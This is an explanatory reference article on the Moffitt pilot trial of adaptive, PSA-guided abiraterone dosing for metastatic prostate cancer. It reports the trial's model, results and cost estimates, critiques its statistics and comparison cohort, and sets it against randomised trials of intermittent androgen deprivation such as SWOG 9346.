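- In 6, at least 20% of the cells were T−, and PSA never fell by half.

Tumours in the last group correspond to the men whom the trial excluded.

In the simulated tumour that Zhang and colleagues call patient 1, a TP cell slows the growth of T− cells 0.9 times as much as another T− cell would, and a T+ cell 0.6 times as much. Solving the equations for the untreated tumour gives about 7,600 TP cells and 6,100 T+ cells. Their combined pressure on the T− cells is 0.9 × 7,600 + 0.6 × 6,100, or about 10,500. This is more than the carrying capacity of 10,000, so a few T− cells that appeared would die out. TP cells alone could exert a pressure of at most 9,000, so the T+ "cheaters" are also needed to stop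 the T− cells from growing.

In the model, abiraterone lowers the limit for TP cells to 100 and the T+ cells die out, leaving almost the whole tumour to the T− cells. Under continuous treatment, T− cells made up 90% of patient 1's tumour on day 4,621 of the simulation. In patient 2, who already had T− cells before treatment, they reached 90% on day 784. Both counts include the simulated time before treatment began. When treatment instead stopped at half the starting PSA and resumed at the starting PSA, T− cells never reached 90% in either patient. Even so, the team expected treatment to fail eventually.

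The team also expected from its simulations that PSA would cycle at different speeds in different men. The more T+ cells a tumour had, the sooner PSA would return to its starting level. A fixed schedule would therefore suit some men and not others, so the team used each man's PSA to decide when to stop and restart his abiraterone.

### The interim results, 2017

The 2017 report covers the 11 men who had been in the trial for more than 10 months. Their PSA cycled, and each cycle lasted from three months to over a year. Only four men had completed two cycles. In all four, PSA fell by more than half when they restarted abiraterone for the third, which was the trial's main outcome.

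One man's cancer progressed on scans at month 11. Two others had PSA progression at 21 and 28 months but no progression on scans, and they stayed in the trial. Two men declined to continue leuprolide, the injection that maintains ADT, at 17 and 20 months but kept taking abiraterone. No side effect was serious enough to require stopping the drug.

On average, the men had taken 47% of the dose they would have taken on continuous therapy. Individual figures ranged from 21% to 87%, and three men had taken less than a quarter of the standard dose.

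For comparison, the team found 16 men whom the same doctors had treated with continuous abiraterone in the previous five years. Like the trial patients, they had a PSA fall of more than half and at least six months of follow-up. All would have been eligible for the trial, but some had been treated before it opened and others had chosen not to take part. The cancer had progressed in 14 of the 16, by both PSA and scans. The median time to progression was 9 months by PSA and 14 months on scans.

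Zhang and colleagues compared the 1 progression among 11 adaptive patients with the 14 among 16 men in the comparison cohort and got a p-value below 0.001. If the schedules were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand trials. They called this test conservative because the adaptive patients had on average been on therapy longer and so had more time to progress. They also ran a worst-case test, which assumed that every man's cancer had progressed by the day of the analysis. The mean time to radiographic progression was then 24 months, against 13.2 months in the comparison cohort, and the p-value was below 0.005.

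The Moffitt team also compared its 11 men with those in COU-AA-302, where half the men on abiraterone had PSA progression by 11.1 months. Only 1 of the 11 had progressed by then (p = 0.006). Too few of the Moffitt men had progressed to calculate a median time to progression, so the team reported only that it was at least 27 months.

### The longer follow-up, 2022

Zhang and colleagues published the fuller analysis in 2022, with results up to 1 January of that year. It covers 17 men who joined between June 2015 and January 2019. The comparison cohort again had 16 men, all now followed until their cancer progressed and they died.

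| Outcome | Adaptive therapy (17 men) | Continuous therapy (16 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to radiographic progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median overall survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Alive at the time of the report | 7 | 0 |
| Still in the trial without progression | 4 | – |
| Average dose, compared with the standard schedule | 54% | 100% |

The hazard ratio for death was 0.41, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.83. The four men still cycling had been in the trial for 53 to 70 months. On average, the men were off abiraterone for 46% of their time in the trial. The report's discussion section gives this figure as 54%, which appears to be a slip, since 54% is the average dose.

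The two groups were similar before treatment on the measures the team recorded. The average age was 67 in the adaptive group and 68 in the comparison cohort, mean PSA was 29.7 and 36.5, and the median Gleason score was 8 and 7. The Gleason score grades how abnormal the cancer looks under a microscope, on a scale from 6 to 10. Nearly all the men in both groups had cancer in their bones, and none had received abiraterone, a similar drug or docetaxel while their cancer was castration-sensitive. Within two months of starting abiraterone, PSA had fallen by half in 15 of the 17 adaptive patients and 12 of the 16 on continuous treatment.

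Outcomes varied widely among the men in the trial. The appendix gives individual times for 16 of the adaptive patients. Three progressed at about 11 months, well before the median for continuous therapy, while four had times of more than 40 months, including one man who was still cycling. Times in the comparison cohort ranged from 3.2 to 26 months. In *Mathematical Biomarkers of Adaptive Therapy Outcomes in Prostate Cancer*, Gallagher, Strobl and colleagues (2026), including Zhang and Gatenby, describe the responses as highly heterogeneous and try to predict them from a man's PSA during his first cycle.

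The adaptive group also changed between the reports. Patient 1002 was one of the 11 men in 2017, but the team left him out of the 2022 analysis because he had not complied with the protocol. They still used his PSA readings to estimate the model's parameters.

### Two men's cycles

Patient 1012 had cancer in his bones, a Gleason score of 8 and a PSA of 4.17 before abiraterone. He was therefore due to stop the drug when his PSA fell to about 2.1 and restart it when his PSA returned to 4.17. Zhang and colleagues found that his PSA rose by 0.6% to 1.7% a day during six pauses in treatment. At those rates PSA doubles in six weeks to nearly four months, so a pause that began at half the starting level would have lasted that long. A pause that began at a tenth of the starting level would have lasted between four and a half months and just over a year.

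Monthly testing made the restarts imprecise. A PSA just under 4.17 at one visit, growing 1.7% a day, would have reached about 6.7 by the next visit four weeks later. In the team's simulations, restarting the drug late did little harm, unlike stopping it late.

By the time of the 2017 report, patient 1012 had taken 21% of the standard dose. He was still cycling on and off abiraterone after more than 1,800 days (about five years). Nobody measured his resistant cells directly, but in the simulation that Zhang and colleagues fitted to his PSA, those cells nearly died out after two to four cycles, and the tumour that grew and shrank from then on was made up of sensitive cells.

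Patient 1011 had a PSA of 2.42 before treatment, cancer in his lymph nodes and a Gleason score of 9. His PSA rose faster during pauses, by 1.9% a day in two of them and 3% in another, so it doubled in 23 to 36 days. He had to restart treatment sooner, and by 2017 he had taken 53% of the standard dose. His cancer progressed at 25.4 months.

From the model's estimates of the two tumours before treatment, one would have expected the opposite outcomes. Patient 1012 had about 28 resistant cells for every 100 sensitive ones, and patient 1011 had fewer than one. Across both groups, men with a higher estimated proportion of resistant cells tended to progress sooner. The two adaptive patients with the highest estimates, 73 and 47 resistant cells for every 100 sensitive ones, progressed at about 11 months. But the exceptions are too large for the starting mixture to be the whole explanation.

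### What the team concluded

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues wrote that their results showed a significant improvement over standard dosing, even with 11 men, but that the results "should be viewed with caution" and larger trials were needed. They made stronger claims in their 2022 report, writing that they had confirmed the superiority of adaptive therapy and that basing the dosing on a mathematical model significantly lengthens both time to progression and survival.

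The researchers also fitted the model to each man's PSA and simulated how he would have done on the other schedule. In these simulations, every man in the comparison cohort would have benefited from adaptive therapy, and no man in the adaptive group would have benefited from continuous treatment. They think this kind of analysis could reduce the need for large, expensive trials.

The Moffitt investigators call for validation in several larger trials. They concede that it is "almost certainly incorrect" to assume, as the model does, that cells compete in the same way in every man. In future trials they plan to stop abiraterone sooner after PSA has halved, and to track the tumour's genetic changes using DNA in the blood.

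### The estimated saving

The 2022 report also quotes a saving of $70,000 per patient a year, from an earlier version of the cost study. Mason and colleagues used Moffitt's billing records for 15 men on adaptive therapy and 21 on continuous therapy, all of whom started abiraterone between June 2012 and December 2017. They priced each item at the 2018 rates of Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. They divided each man's total cost by the number of years until his cancer progressed or his follow-up ended, and averaged the results.

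| Mean cost per patient per year | Adaptive therapy | Continuous therapy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abiraterone (total minus other care) | $65,210 | $124,460 | $59,250 |
| All other care | $13,883 | $22,322 | $8,439 |
| Total | $79,093 | $146,782 | $67,689 |

Almost nine-tenths of the saving came from using less abiraterone. The difference in the cost of other care was not statistically significant. Scans cost more for the adaptive patients, at $6,593 a year against $2,672, partly because the trial required more of them. Other drugs cost more for the men on continuous therapy, mostly because of denosumab, which protects against bone loss.

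Median time to progression in this analysis was 25.8 months on adaptive therapy and 12.1 months on continuous therapy. Mason and colleagues therefore calculate that two years of adaptive therapy cost about $158,000, only about $11,400 more than one year of continuous therapy.

The saving depends on the price of abiraterone. Mason and colleagues used the branded drug's list price of $108 for 250 milligrams, less 13%, which comes to about $11,400 a month at the full dose. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the monthly cost could exceed $6,000. At $6,000, the saving on the drug would be about $31,000 a year. Generic versions, which reached the market in 2018 and 2019, were listed at $14 to $97 for 250 milligrams. At $97 most of the saving remains, but at $14, with the other assumptions unchanged, the saving on abiraterone falls to about $7,700 a year.

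## How much can 17 treated men and 16 unrandomised controls show?

As of January 2022, the median time to radiographic progression was 33.5 months for the 17 men on adaptive therapy and 14.3 months for the 16 controls. Nobody can know how long the treated men would have gone without progression on continuous abiraterone, so the estimate of the benefit depends on how comparable the controls were. Zhang and colleagues published enough individual patient data to check this in some detail. The calculations below are this reference's own unless attributed to a source.

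### Mistry's critique and the team's reply

Hitesh Mistry, of the University of Manchester, criticised the 2017 report in the same journal. Mistry (2021), *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, objected that the report gave no prognostic factors for either group and did not describe the men in the comparison cohort. A prognostic factor is anything that predicts how a patient will do whatever the treatment. Mistry named three blood measurements from the US regulator's statistical review of abiraterone. They were lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that leaks from damaged cells, alkaline phosphatase, which rises when cancer is active in bone, and haemoglobin, which tends to fall as the disease advances. If the comparison cohort had worse values, its cancers would have progressed sooner on any schedule, and the difference would have been wrongly attributed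 to the schedule, a problem statisticians call confounding.

His other objection was that the Moffitt men were not comparable with those in COU-AA-302, who joined that trial before their first dose of abiraterone. The Moffitt men joined only after the drug had halved their PSA. Mistry concluded that evidence for the superiority of adaptive therapy "still does not exist", and that patients should stay on continuous dosing until a well-conducted randomised trial had tested the adaptive approach.

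In *Response to Mistry*, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) called his questions legitimate and wrote that they had raised the same ones themselves. They conceded almost all of his point about COU-AA-302. The published data had not let them pick out men similar to their own patients, so the longer control at Moffitt could reflect either a benefit or the selection of a favourable group, which is why they had added the comparison cohort.

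They defended the comparison on prognostic factors with a table of every man's Gleason score, sites of spread and PSA before abiraterone. Neither Gleason score (p = 0.77) nor PSA (p = 0.69) differed significantly between the groups. They added that haemoglobin was above 10 in all the men. They could not compare LDH because doctors had not routinely measured it in the comparison cohort, and did not mention alkaline phosphatase.

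This answers only part of the objection. Haemoglobin above 10 rules out severe anaemia, but one group could still have averaged 14 and the other 11. The trial men had a monthly blood panel that normally includes alkaline phosphatase, so the team probably had those values for at least one group. The p-values are also weak reassurance, because with 16 and 17 men a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the groups are about one standard deviation apart, which is a large gap. In the team's table, 7 of the 16 comparison men had a PSA above 50 before treatment, against 4 of the 17 adaptive patients. This could easily be chance, but a chance imbalance affects outcomes as much as any other.

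The 2022 report has a fuller table. Three men in each group had been on ADT for less than 12 months before abiraterone, which is a useful match because a short response to ADT usually means aggressive disease. Five men in the comparison group and seven in the adaptive group had first received ADT before their cancer spread. But Zhang and colleagues still did not report LDH, alkaline phosphatase, haemoglobin, ECOG grades or the number of bone lesions, and they did not cite Mistry's critique.

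### What eLife's reviewers asked

The journal eLife published the 2022 report with comments from two anonymous reviewers. Both were positive, and the editor wrote in a summary that the implications were "broad and compelling" but noted the small sample. The first reviewer thought the new data clearly confirmed that adaptive therapy had improved time to progression and survival.

Most of that reviewer's doubts were about the mathematics. The reviewer asked why Zhang and colleagues gave every man the same competition coefficient if it decides whether adaptive therapy works. They agreed that it probably differs between men, but replied that their method could only estimate one value from all the patients together. The reviewer also warned that overtreatment explains the failures only within a simple model, and that more complicated mixtures of cells could change that explanation.

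The second reviewer's concerns were closer to Mistry's. The reviewer asked for evidence that the groups did not differ in earlier treatment and for a summary of each patient's clinical features. The reviewer also noted that the sample was too small for an analysis adjusting for several factors. In response, the team added the table of patient characteristics. The same reviewer asked what percentage of men with castration-resistant cancer could benefit, counting those whose PSA never halves. Zhang and colleagues answered with a graph of time to progression against the estimated share of resistant cells, which does not give a percentage.

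Neither reviewer asked the questions that matter most to the comparison: how the team found the 16 comparison men, when follow-up began for each group, and why progression during a pause did not count.

The graph was an attempt to deal with confounding. At every estimated share of resistant cells, adaptive patients took longer to progress. The estimates do not suggest that the comparison men started out worse, since their median was 3.4 resistant cells per 100 sensitive ones, compared with 6.7 in the adaptive group. But the model infers these starting shares from PSA readings taken during treatment, so a man whose PSA soon rises on abiraterone gets a high estimate because of that rise. The estimates therefore already contain part of the outcome, and adjusting for them cannot replace adjusting for a measurement taken before treatment.

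### The men in each group

The team has described the comparison cohort in three ways. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues wrote that these men had either started treatment before the trial opened or declined to join. The 2021 reply says only that all of them had met the entry conditions and chosen standard treatment. The 2022 report says the cohort came from a review of the charts of men treated "during the time of the study enrollment", but also calls them historical controls. The average PSA is the same to two decimal places in 2021 and 2022, so these are almost certainly the same 16 men throughout.

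The differences matter because the two ways into the cohort carry different biases. Men who turn down a trial with monthly visits may be frailer, live further away or have more worrying symptoms. Men treated before the trial opened could not have turned it down, but they had fewer drugs available after abiraterone failed, which affects survival. According to the 2021 reply, some adaptive patients joined new trials after they progressed, which gave them further options. Zhang and colleagues did not report what either group received after progression, so we cannot tell how much of the 27-month difference in survival came from later treatment.

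However, the trial accepted men with an ECOG grade of 2, while the comparison men had grades of 0 or 1. If any grade 2 men joined, the adaptive group started at a disadvantage.

It is also unclear exactly who the 17 adaptive patients were. The table in the 2021 reply lists 17 men, numbered 1001 to 1020 with 1008, 1013 and 1019 missing. The 2022 analysis was supposed to exclude one of them, patient 1002, for not complying with the protocol. That would leave 16, and the appendix gives times to progression for exactly 16, but the main text still reports 17. Its average PSA of 29.7 matches the average for all 17 men in the 2021 table; without 1002 it would be 27.9. Either he stayed in the analysis, or another man replaced him and nobody updated the average.

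Missing patient numbers don't prove that the team dropped anyone, because a clinic may number a man who then fails a screening test and never starts. But the registry lists 19 participants, and Zhang and colleagues refer to 17 "evaluable" patients without saying what made a man evaluable. Leaving out men who break the protocol is a known source of bias, because patients often abandon a schedule when it is going badly. Randomised trials avoid this by analysing each man in the group he was randomly assigned to. Nobody in the comparison cohort could have been left out for this reason, since men on ordinary care had no protocol to break.

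The 2017 analysis also filtered its patients, covering only men who had been "on the trial sufficiently long (>10 months)". This is harmless if it means men who joined more than 10 months earlier, but if it means men who were still in the trial after 10 months, it removes early failures. Patients 1004, 1008 and 1013 are missing from that analysis. The 2022 appendix lists patient 1004 as progressing at 11.0 months, slightly later than patient 1010, whom the 2017 analysis did include. Patient numbers may not follow the order of joining, so patient 1004 could have joined too recently to be included.

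This makes little difference to the main test in the 2017 report. Counting patient 1004 as a second progression gives 2 of 12 treated men against 14 of 16 controls, and the p-value stays below 0.001. If all three missing men had progressed, the treated group would have 4 progressions in 14 men, with a p-value of about 0.002.

### When the clock started

Neither report states whether the team counted an adaptive patient's time to progression from his first dose of abiraterone or from the day he joined the trial. The two could be months apart, because he could join only after his PSA had halved and the protocol set no deadline for joining.

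The dates suggest that time was counted from each man's first dose of abiraterone, not from when he joined the trial. The first man joined in June 2015. In the worst-case test of 2017, the 11 men had a mean of 24 months, including one whose cancer progressed at month 11, so the other ten averaged about 25. Counting back 25 months from publication in late November 2017 gives October 2015. The analysis must have been done some months before publication to leave time for peer review, which puts the average start close to the opening of the trial or before it. Ten men are unlikely to have all joined in the first weeks, so several had probably been taking abiraterone for a while before they joined.

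If so, the adaptive group's time to progression included months when its members could not have progressed. A man whose cancer progressed in his third month on abiraterone would never have joined the group, but the same man in the comparison cohort would count as an early progression. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, and it always favours the group with the entry delay.

According to the individual times in the 2022 appendix, seven of the 16 comparison men had progressed by month 9, three of them by 4.2 months. Among the 16 adaptive patients with listed times, the first progression came at 10.7 months. Some of that gap may be a real benefit, but the earliest part is hard to attribute to the schedule, since both groups took the same daily dose until the adaptive patients' first pause. If 3 in 16 men normally progress by 4.2 months, the chance of seeing none among 17 is about 3%.

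A standard remedy is to start follow-up for everyone at a later date and count only the men who have not progressed by then, which removes any credit for earlier survival. Starting at 10 months leaves the adaptive median at about 30 months and raises the comparison median from 14.3 to about 17.5. Immortal time could therefore account for about 3 months of the roughly 16-month difference in medians.

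### Progression during a pause, and closer monitoring

There is a reasonable clinical argument for not counting progression during a pause, because a tumour that grows without the drug and shrinks again with it has not become resistant. But not counting it means the team measured how long abiraterone kept working in the adaptive group and how long the cancer went without progressing in the comparison cohort.

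Zhang and colleagues do not report how many men progressed during a pause. Because scans were 12 weeks apart, any who did would have gained at least about three months in measured time to progression, and much more if the drug worked again. Overall survival avoids this problem but is just as open to confounding and immortal time bias.

The trial team also checked PSA more often than doctors did in the comparison cohort. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why more trial patients had a recorded fall of 50% within the first month. Frequent tests detect a fall sooner, even if it happens no earlier. Billing records in the Moffitt cost study suggest that the adaptive patients also had more scans. Because frequent scans find progression earlier, this would have shortened the adaptive group's recorded time to progression and made the schedule look worse than it was. But regular visits to a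 specialist clinic may reveal other problems early and lengthen survival.

### Checking the statistics

The least convincing number in the 2017 report is a mean of 17.2 months to radiographic progression in COU-AA-302. That trial published a median of 16.5 months but no mean, and the Moffitt team wanted a mean to test its patients against. Zhang and colleagues stated that the mean could not exceed 17.2, whether progression times followed a Poisson or a binomial distribution. The figure seems to come from the fact that a Poisson distribution's mean is never more than 0.69 above its median.

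The Poisson distribution describes counts, such as the number of progressions a clinic sees in a month, and fits waiting times badly. With a mean of 17.2, it would put nearly all men between 9 and 25 months. Times to progression in the Moffitt comparison cohort had a standard deviation of 7.4 months, twice that of a Poisson distribution with the same mean. Waiting times are usually modelled first with an exponential distribution, which assumes a constant risk of progression. Its mean is the median divided by 0.693, which here gives 23.8 months.

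The worst-case mean for the adaptive patients was 24 months. Zhang and colleagues compared this with a control figure of 17.2 months, got a p-value below 0.001 and wrote that they could demonstrate superiority. Against a control figure of 23.8 months, there is almost no difference to test, so this comparison offers no evidence either way. It doesn't show that adaptive therapy failed, because the 24 months assumed that ten men who were still doing well had all progressed on the day of the analysis.

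The comparison with COU-AA-302 on PSA progression has a different fault. Only 1 of the 11 men had progressed by the larger trial's median time, and the p-value of 0.006 is the chance of getting 0 or 1 heads in 11 coin tosses. But PSA had already halved in all 11 men and, on the stricter reading of the entry rule, they had all lasted at least 10 months. The report also doesn't define PSA progression for a schedule that deliberately lets PSA rise again.

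The team calls its main test conservative because the comparison men had spent less time on therapy. That reasoning is circular, since time on therapy ends when the cancer progresses. The relevant measure is how long each man could have been followed. Some of the comparison men had started up to five years earlier, so they probably had more time in which to progress.

The timing of the first publication also made a favourable result more likely. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the 2017 paper was submitted when the benefit "achieved statistical significance". Researchers who check accumulating results and publish once the p-value is low enough will find effects that aren't real too often, and will overestimate the size of the effects they find. Large trials such as COU-AA-302 set stricter thresholds for early analyses. This is less of a concern now that the difference has persisted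 through much longer follow-up.

The 2022 survival result contains an inconsistency. Zhang and colleagues give a hazard ratio for death of 0.41, a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.83 and a p-value below 0.001. The interval and the p-value can be checked against each other:

- The logarithm of 0.41 is −0.89.
- The logarithms of the interval's two ends are 1.42 apart, and a 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is 0.36.
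- Dividing 0.89 by 0.36 gives 2.46 standard errors, which corresponds to p = 0.014.

Rounding in the published figures could move this p-value of 0.014 to between about 0.011 and 0.018, but not to 0.001. Different tests can disagree somewhat in small samples, though rarely by a factor of ten or more. The published value may have come from the analysis of time to progression, where a value below 0.001 is correct. A survival result with p = 0.014 is still significant by the usual standard, but a few chance differences between the groups could explain it much more easily.

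Two other figures changed shortly before publication. The preprint of *Multidisciplinary analysis of evolution based Abiraterone treatment* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) reported a median time to progression of 30.4 months, with men off the drug for 59% of the time. The published paper reports 33.5 months and 46%. The appendix lists 16 times to progression with a median of 30.4 months, and adding a seventeenth man could move that only to between 30.1 and 30.6. The higher figure may come from a method that allows for men who left before progressing, but the paper does not explain the change. For the comparison cohort, the appendix agrees with the published 14.3 months. As of May 2026, the paper's publication history showed no correction.

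### How much bias would it take?

The comparison can be rerun under less favourable assumptions using the times in the appendix. The p-values in the table come from a log-rank test, which compares the two groups' progressions at each point in time among the men still at risk. For the comparison group, the test uses the 15 men whose individual times appear in the appendix.

| Assumption | Median, adaptive | Median, continuous | p-value |
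|---|---|---|---|
| Times as the appendix lists them | 30.4 months | 14.3 months | 0.0001 |
| Count only men without progression at 10 months | 30.4 months | about 17.5 months | 0.01 |
| Add four missing men, all progressing at 3 months | 24.2 months | 14.3 months | 0.005 |
| Add those four, and take 6 months off every other adaptive time | 18.2 months | 14.3 months | 0.07 |

The four missing men are patient 1002 and the three absent patient numbers, which would account for everyone from 1001 to 1020. Six months is a deliberately harsh allowance for retreatment after progression and for time on abiraterone before joining the trial. None of these problems removes the difference alone, but together, at their worst, they reduce it to about 4 months, which could be chance. Closing the whole gap by correcting the timing alone would mean taking 16 months off every adaptive patient's time, and nothing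 in the protocol could have produced an error that large.

Confounding is harder to bound because it depends on measurements nobody has published. Suppose that some factor, such as a high LDH, triples a man's risk of death at any moment, and that no adaptive patient has it. If a share p of the comparison cohort has it, that cohort's death rate is 1 + 2p times what it would otherwise be. To explain the full hazard ratio of 0.41, the rate would have to be 2.44 times as high, so p would have to be 72%, or about 12 of the 16 men. An imbalance that extreme is very unlikely. But just two such men in the comparison cohort and none in the adaptive group would make the survival result inconclusive, by pushing the upper end of the confidence interval from 0.83 to above 1. These figures are approximate, since the highest-risk men die first and the ratio changes over time. Some survival benefit is plausible,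 but a small, unremarkable imbalance could account for the statistical significance.

COU-AA-302 gives another reason to think the comparison cohort did unusually badly. Half of the men on abiraterone in that trial were free of radiographic progression at 16.5 months, and 62% had seen their PSA halve. Among the men whose PSA halved, the progression-free share was 50% if they did no better than the rest, and 81% (50/62) if they included every man who was progression-free. The rate for men like those at Moffitt should lie between these limits. All 16 men in the comparison cohort had seen their PSA halve, but only 5 or 6 of them (31% to 38%) were progression-free at 16.5 months. In the adaptive group, 13 of the 16 men with listed times (81%) were progression-free at that point.

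The comparison cohort therefore fell below the range and the adaptive group reached the top of it. The comparison cohort's median survival of 31.3 months was also shorter than the 34.7 months for all the men on abiraterone in COU-AA-302. In 2022 Zhang's team partly answered this by citing a recent series from ordinary practice in which men progressed after a median of 13.0 months, so the comparison cohort's 14.3 months may be typical outside large trials. But the adaptive patients were trial participants, with a trial's entry checks and monthly visits. If ordinary patients do worse than trial patients, that would account for part of the difference between the Moffitt groups.

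The four men still cycling after 53 to 70 months are less exceptional than they seem. If the risk of progression in COU-AA-302 had stayed constant, about 11% of the men would have been progression-free at 53 months. If all of them were men whose PSA had halved, they would make up 17% of the men with that response, or 3 in 17. The risk may not have stayed constant, and with so few men, four can't be distinguished from three. It is more distinctive that these men went this long on roughly half the drug.

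### What the team says a pilot is for

The trial was never designed to settle the question, which is the best reply to most of these objections. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues described it as a "proof of concept" pilot and said this was why it had no randomised control group. They published when it appeared highly likely that men were benefiting, and offered what statistical support they could. They had planned to follow it with a randomised trial, but doctors began using abiraterone earlier, in castration-sensitive disease, and patients like those in the pilot became scarce, so they started a second adaptive trial in castration-sensitive cancer.

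The registry mostly supports this account. The official title calls the trial a pilot, and the primary and secondary aims listed by the US National Cancer Institute are all to "describe" outcomes, including the time before a man's ECOG grade worsened. Describing outcomes doesn't require a control group. However, neither report gives the result on ECOG grade or the separate results for black and non-black men that were planned in the registry. And according to the plain-language summary on Veeva, a site that republishes registry entries, the purpose was to find out whether the on–off schedule would prolong the cancer's response to the drug, which does require a comparison.

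The trial succeeded as a pilot. It showed that a clinic can run the schedule, that PSA usually falls again when men restart abiraterone, and that some men can continue this way for years. But the team later claimed more than a pilot this small could support. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues wrote that they had confirmed superiority and had made the cohort large enough to detect a 50% increase in time to progression. By the standard formula, a randomised comparison needs about 190 progressions for an 80% chance of detecting an increase of that size. With 33 men, the chance is about 20%.

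Small studies that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it, because only a large observed difference can reach significance with so few patients. So even if adaptive abiraterone works, the true gain is probably smaller than 19 months. Mistry's request for a randomised trial was therefore reasonable. *ANZadapt* is such a trial, and plans to assign 168 men at random to adaptive or continuous treatment.

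## Had trials of intermittent hormone therapy already answered the question?

When the Moffitt trial opened in 2015, other researchers had been testing breaks from hormone treatment for two decades, in randomised trials with hundreds of men or more. In this approach, called intermittent ADT, a man takes ADT for several months, stops if his PSA has fallen far enough, and restarts once it has risen again. The main attraction was relief from side effects, but some researchers also hoped that pauses would delay resistance.

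That hope came from animal experiments, which gave conflicting results. The reasoning, as Hussain, Tangen and colleagues describe it in *Intermittent versus Continuous Androgen Deprivation in Prostate Cancer* (2013), was that if testosterone returned before the cancer progressed, the surviving cells might produce a tumour that still depended on it. In one animal model, pausing treatment almost tripled the mean time to castration resistance, but in a second model, in rats, it controlled the tumours less well than permanent castration.

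In a later experiment on mice carrying a human prostate tumour, pausing treatment also gave worse results. *Risk of Hormone Escape in a Human Prostate Cancer Model* reports that continuous treatment with degarelix, a drug that stops the testes making testosterone, halted every tumour, and the cancer came back in only 8 of 20 mice. Another 14 mice had one dose, which shrank all their tumours, and a second only when the tumour had doubled in volume. The second dose did nothing in 6 of them and little in the other 8. Under containment, the second dose should have worked, because a tumour that regrows without the drug should consist mostly of sensitive cells. But the experiment used only one tumour line.

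### SWOG 9346

The largest trial of intermittent ADT in metastatic disease was SWOG 9346, run by the American research network SWOG. Between 1995 and 2008 it enrolled 3,040 men with newly diagnosed metastatic cancer that still responded to hormones. All of them began with an induction period of seven months of uninterrupted treatment with goserelin, which shuts down testosterone production in the testes, and bicalutamide, which blocks the androgen receptor.

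Only men whose PSA was 4 or lower, and not rising, at the end of induction could be randomly assigned to intermittent or continuous treatment. The researchers randomly assigned 1,749 men and analysed 1,535, 770 on intermittent and 765 on continuous treatment. The men who did not reach this stage lived for a median of 1.7 years. Like the Moffitt trial, SWOG 9346 tested pausing only in men whose cancers had responded well, the group in whom it should work according to the Moffitt model.

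Men in the intermittent group stopped both drugs. They restarted when their PSA reached 20, or its original level if that had been below 20. Their doctors could restart treatment earlier, at a PSA of 10 or if symptoms appeared. After another seven months of treatment, they could pause again if their PSA was back to 4 or lower. The median man was on treatment 47% of the time, close to the average dose of 54% in the Moffitt trial.

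| Outcome | Intermittent | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 483 of 770 | 445 of 765 |
| Median survival after randomisation | 5.1 years | 5.8 years |
| Median survival, minimal disease | 5.4 years | 6.9 years |
| Median survival, extensive disease | 4.9 years | 4.4 years |
| Share of deaths due to prostate cancer, where the cause was known | 80% | 73% |
| Severe treatment-related side effects | 30.4% | 32.7% |

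SWOG 9346 was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether intermittent treatment was at worst slightly less effective than continuous treatment. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20% in the risk of death, so the whole confidence interval for the hazard ratio had to lie below 1.20. The hazard ratio for death with intermittent treatment was 1.10, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.23. Because the interval extended past 1.20, the trial did not establish non-inferiority, but the interval also included 1.00, so pausing was not shown to be worse. Hussain and colleagues called the result inconclusive, and added that pausing may compromise survival, since nearly the whole interval favoured continuous treatment.

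The case for adaptive therapy rests on a stronger claim, that pausing treatment is better. SWOG 9346 is much more informative about that claim. The 95% confidence interval for its hazard ratio for death ran from 0.97 to 1.25, so the data are hard to reconcile with a reduction in the risk of death of more than about 3%. The hazard ratio for death in the Moffitt trial was 0.41. In a statement from the Rogel Cancer Center at the University of Michigan, Hussain said that intermittent therapy was "certainly not better" and that her team could not even call it comparable.

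The 20% margin allowed a larger loss of survival time than the researchers had intended. They had expected men on continuous treatment to live for a median of 35 months, so the margin would have been about 7 months. Because the men lived much longer, it came to a year, and Hussain and colleagues wrote that such a loss would no longer be acceptable. Tightening the margin to 15% would have required another 1,000 men.

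The survival curves separated only four or five years after randomisation, so a shorter trial would have found no difference. The gap was confined to men with minimal disease, meaning cancer only in the spine, pelvic bones or lymph nodes. Their hazard ratio was 1.19, against 1.02 in men with more widespread cancer. The two confidence intervals overlap heavily, and Hussain and colleagues warn against reading much into the subgroups. The difference could still be weak support for containment, because competition should matter more in a larger tumour.

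Men did feel somewhat better during the pauses. After three months, the share reporting erectile dysfunction had fallen by 7 percentage points in the intermittent group and risen by 2 in the continuous group. Mental health was about 3 points better in the intermittent group on a 100-point scale. The men knew which treatment they were getting, so some of the improvement may have come from being told they could stop. Hussain and colleagues write that the benefit did not last beyond month 3, but their table shows a 10-point difference in erectile dysfunction at month 9 (p < 0.001). By month 15, when 78% of the intermittent group had resumed hormone treatment, the difference had mostly disappeared.

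### The other randomised trials

A year earlier, *Intermittent Androgen Suppression for Rising PSA Level after Radiotherapy* (Crook, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2012) had reached a more favourable conclusion in men whose PSA was rising after radiotherapy but who had no metastases. Hussain and colleagues report that median survival was 8.8 years with intermittent treatment and 9.1 years with continuous treatment, and that the trial concluded intermittent treatment was not inferior.

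Hussain and colleagues urge caution about that conclusion for two reasons. The trial's margin allowed a 25% increase in the risk of death, which would shorten a median survival of 9.1 years by 1.8 years. Also, only 41% of the deaths were from prostate cancer, because the men had little cancer and the median follow-up was 6.9 years. Deaths from other causes are common in older men and can hide a difference in how well each schedule controls the tumour.

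Deaths from prostate cancer are a better test of containment than deaths from all causes, because resistance should show up most clearly in them. Two further trials reported these deaths. FinnProstate VII, which *EORTC 2238 “De-Escalate”* summarises, gave 852 men with locally advanced or metastatic cancer 24 weeks of ADT, then randomised the 554 whose PSA had fallen enough. The review *An Update on the Changing Indications for Androgen Deprivation Therapy* includes the other, a European trial.

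| Deaths from prostate cancer | Intermittent | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Crook and colleagues | 120 | 94 |
| European trial | 106 | 84 |
| FinnProstate VII | 117 | 131 |
| Total | 343 | 309 |

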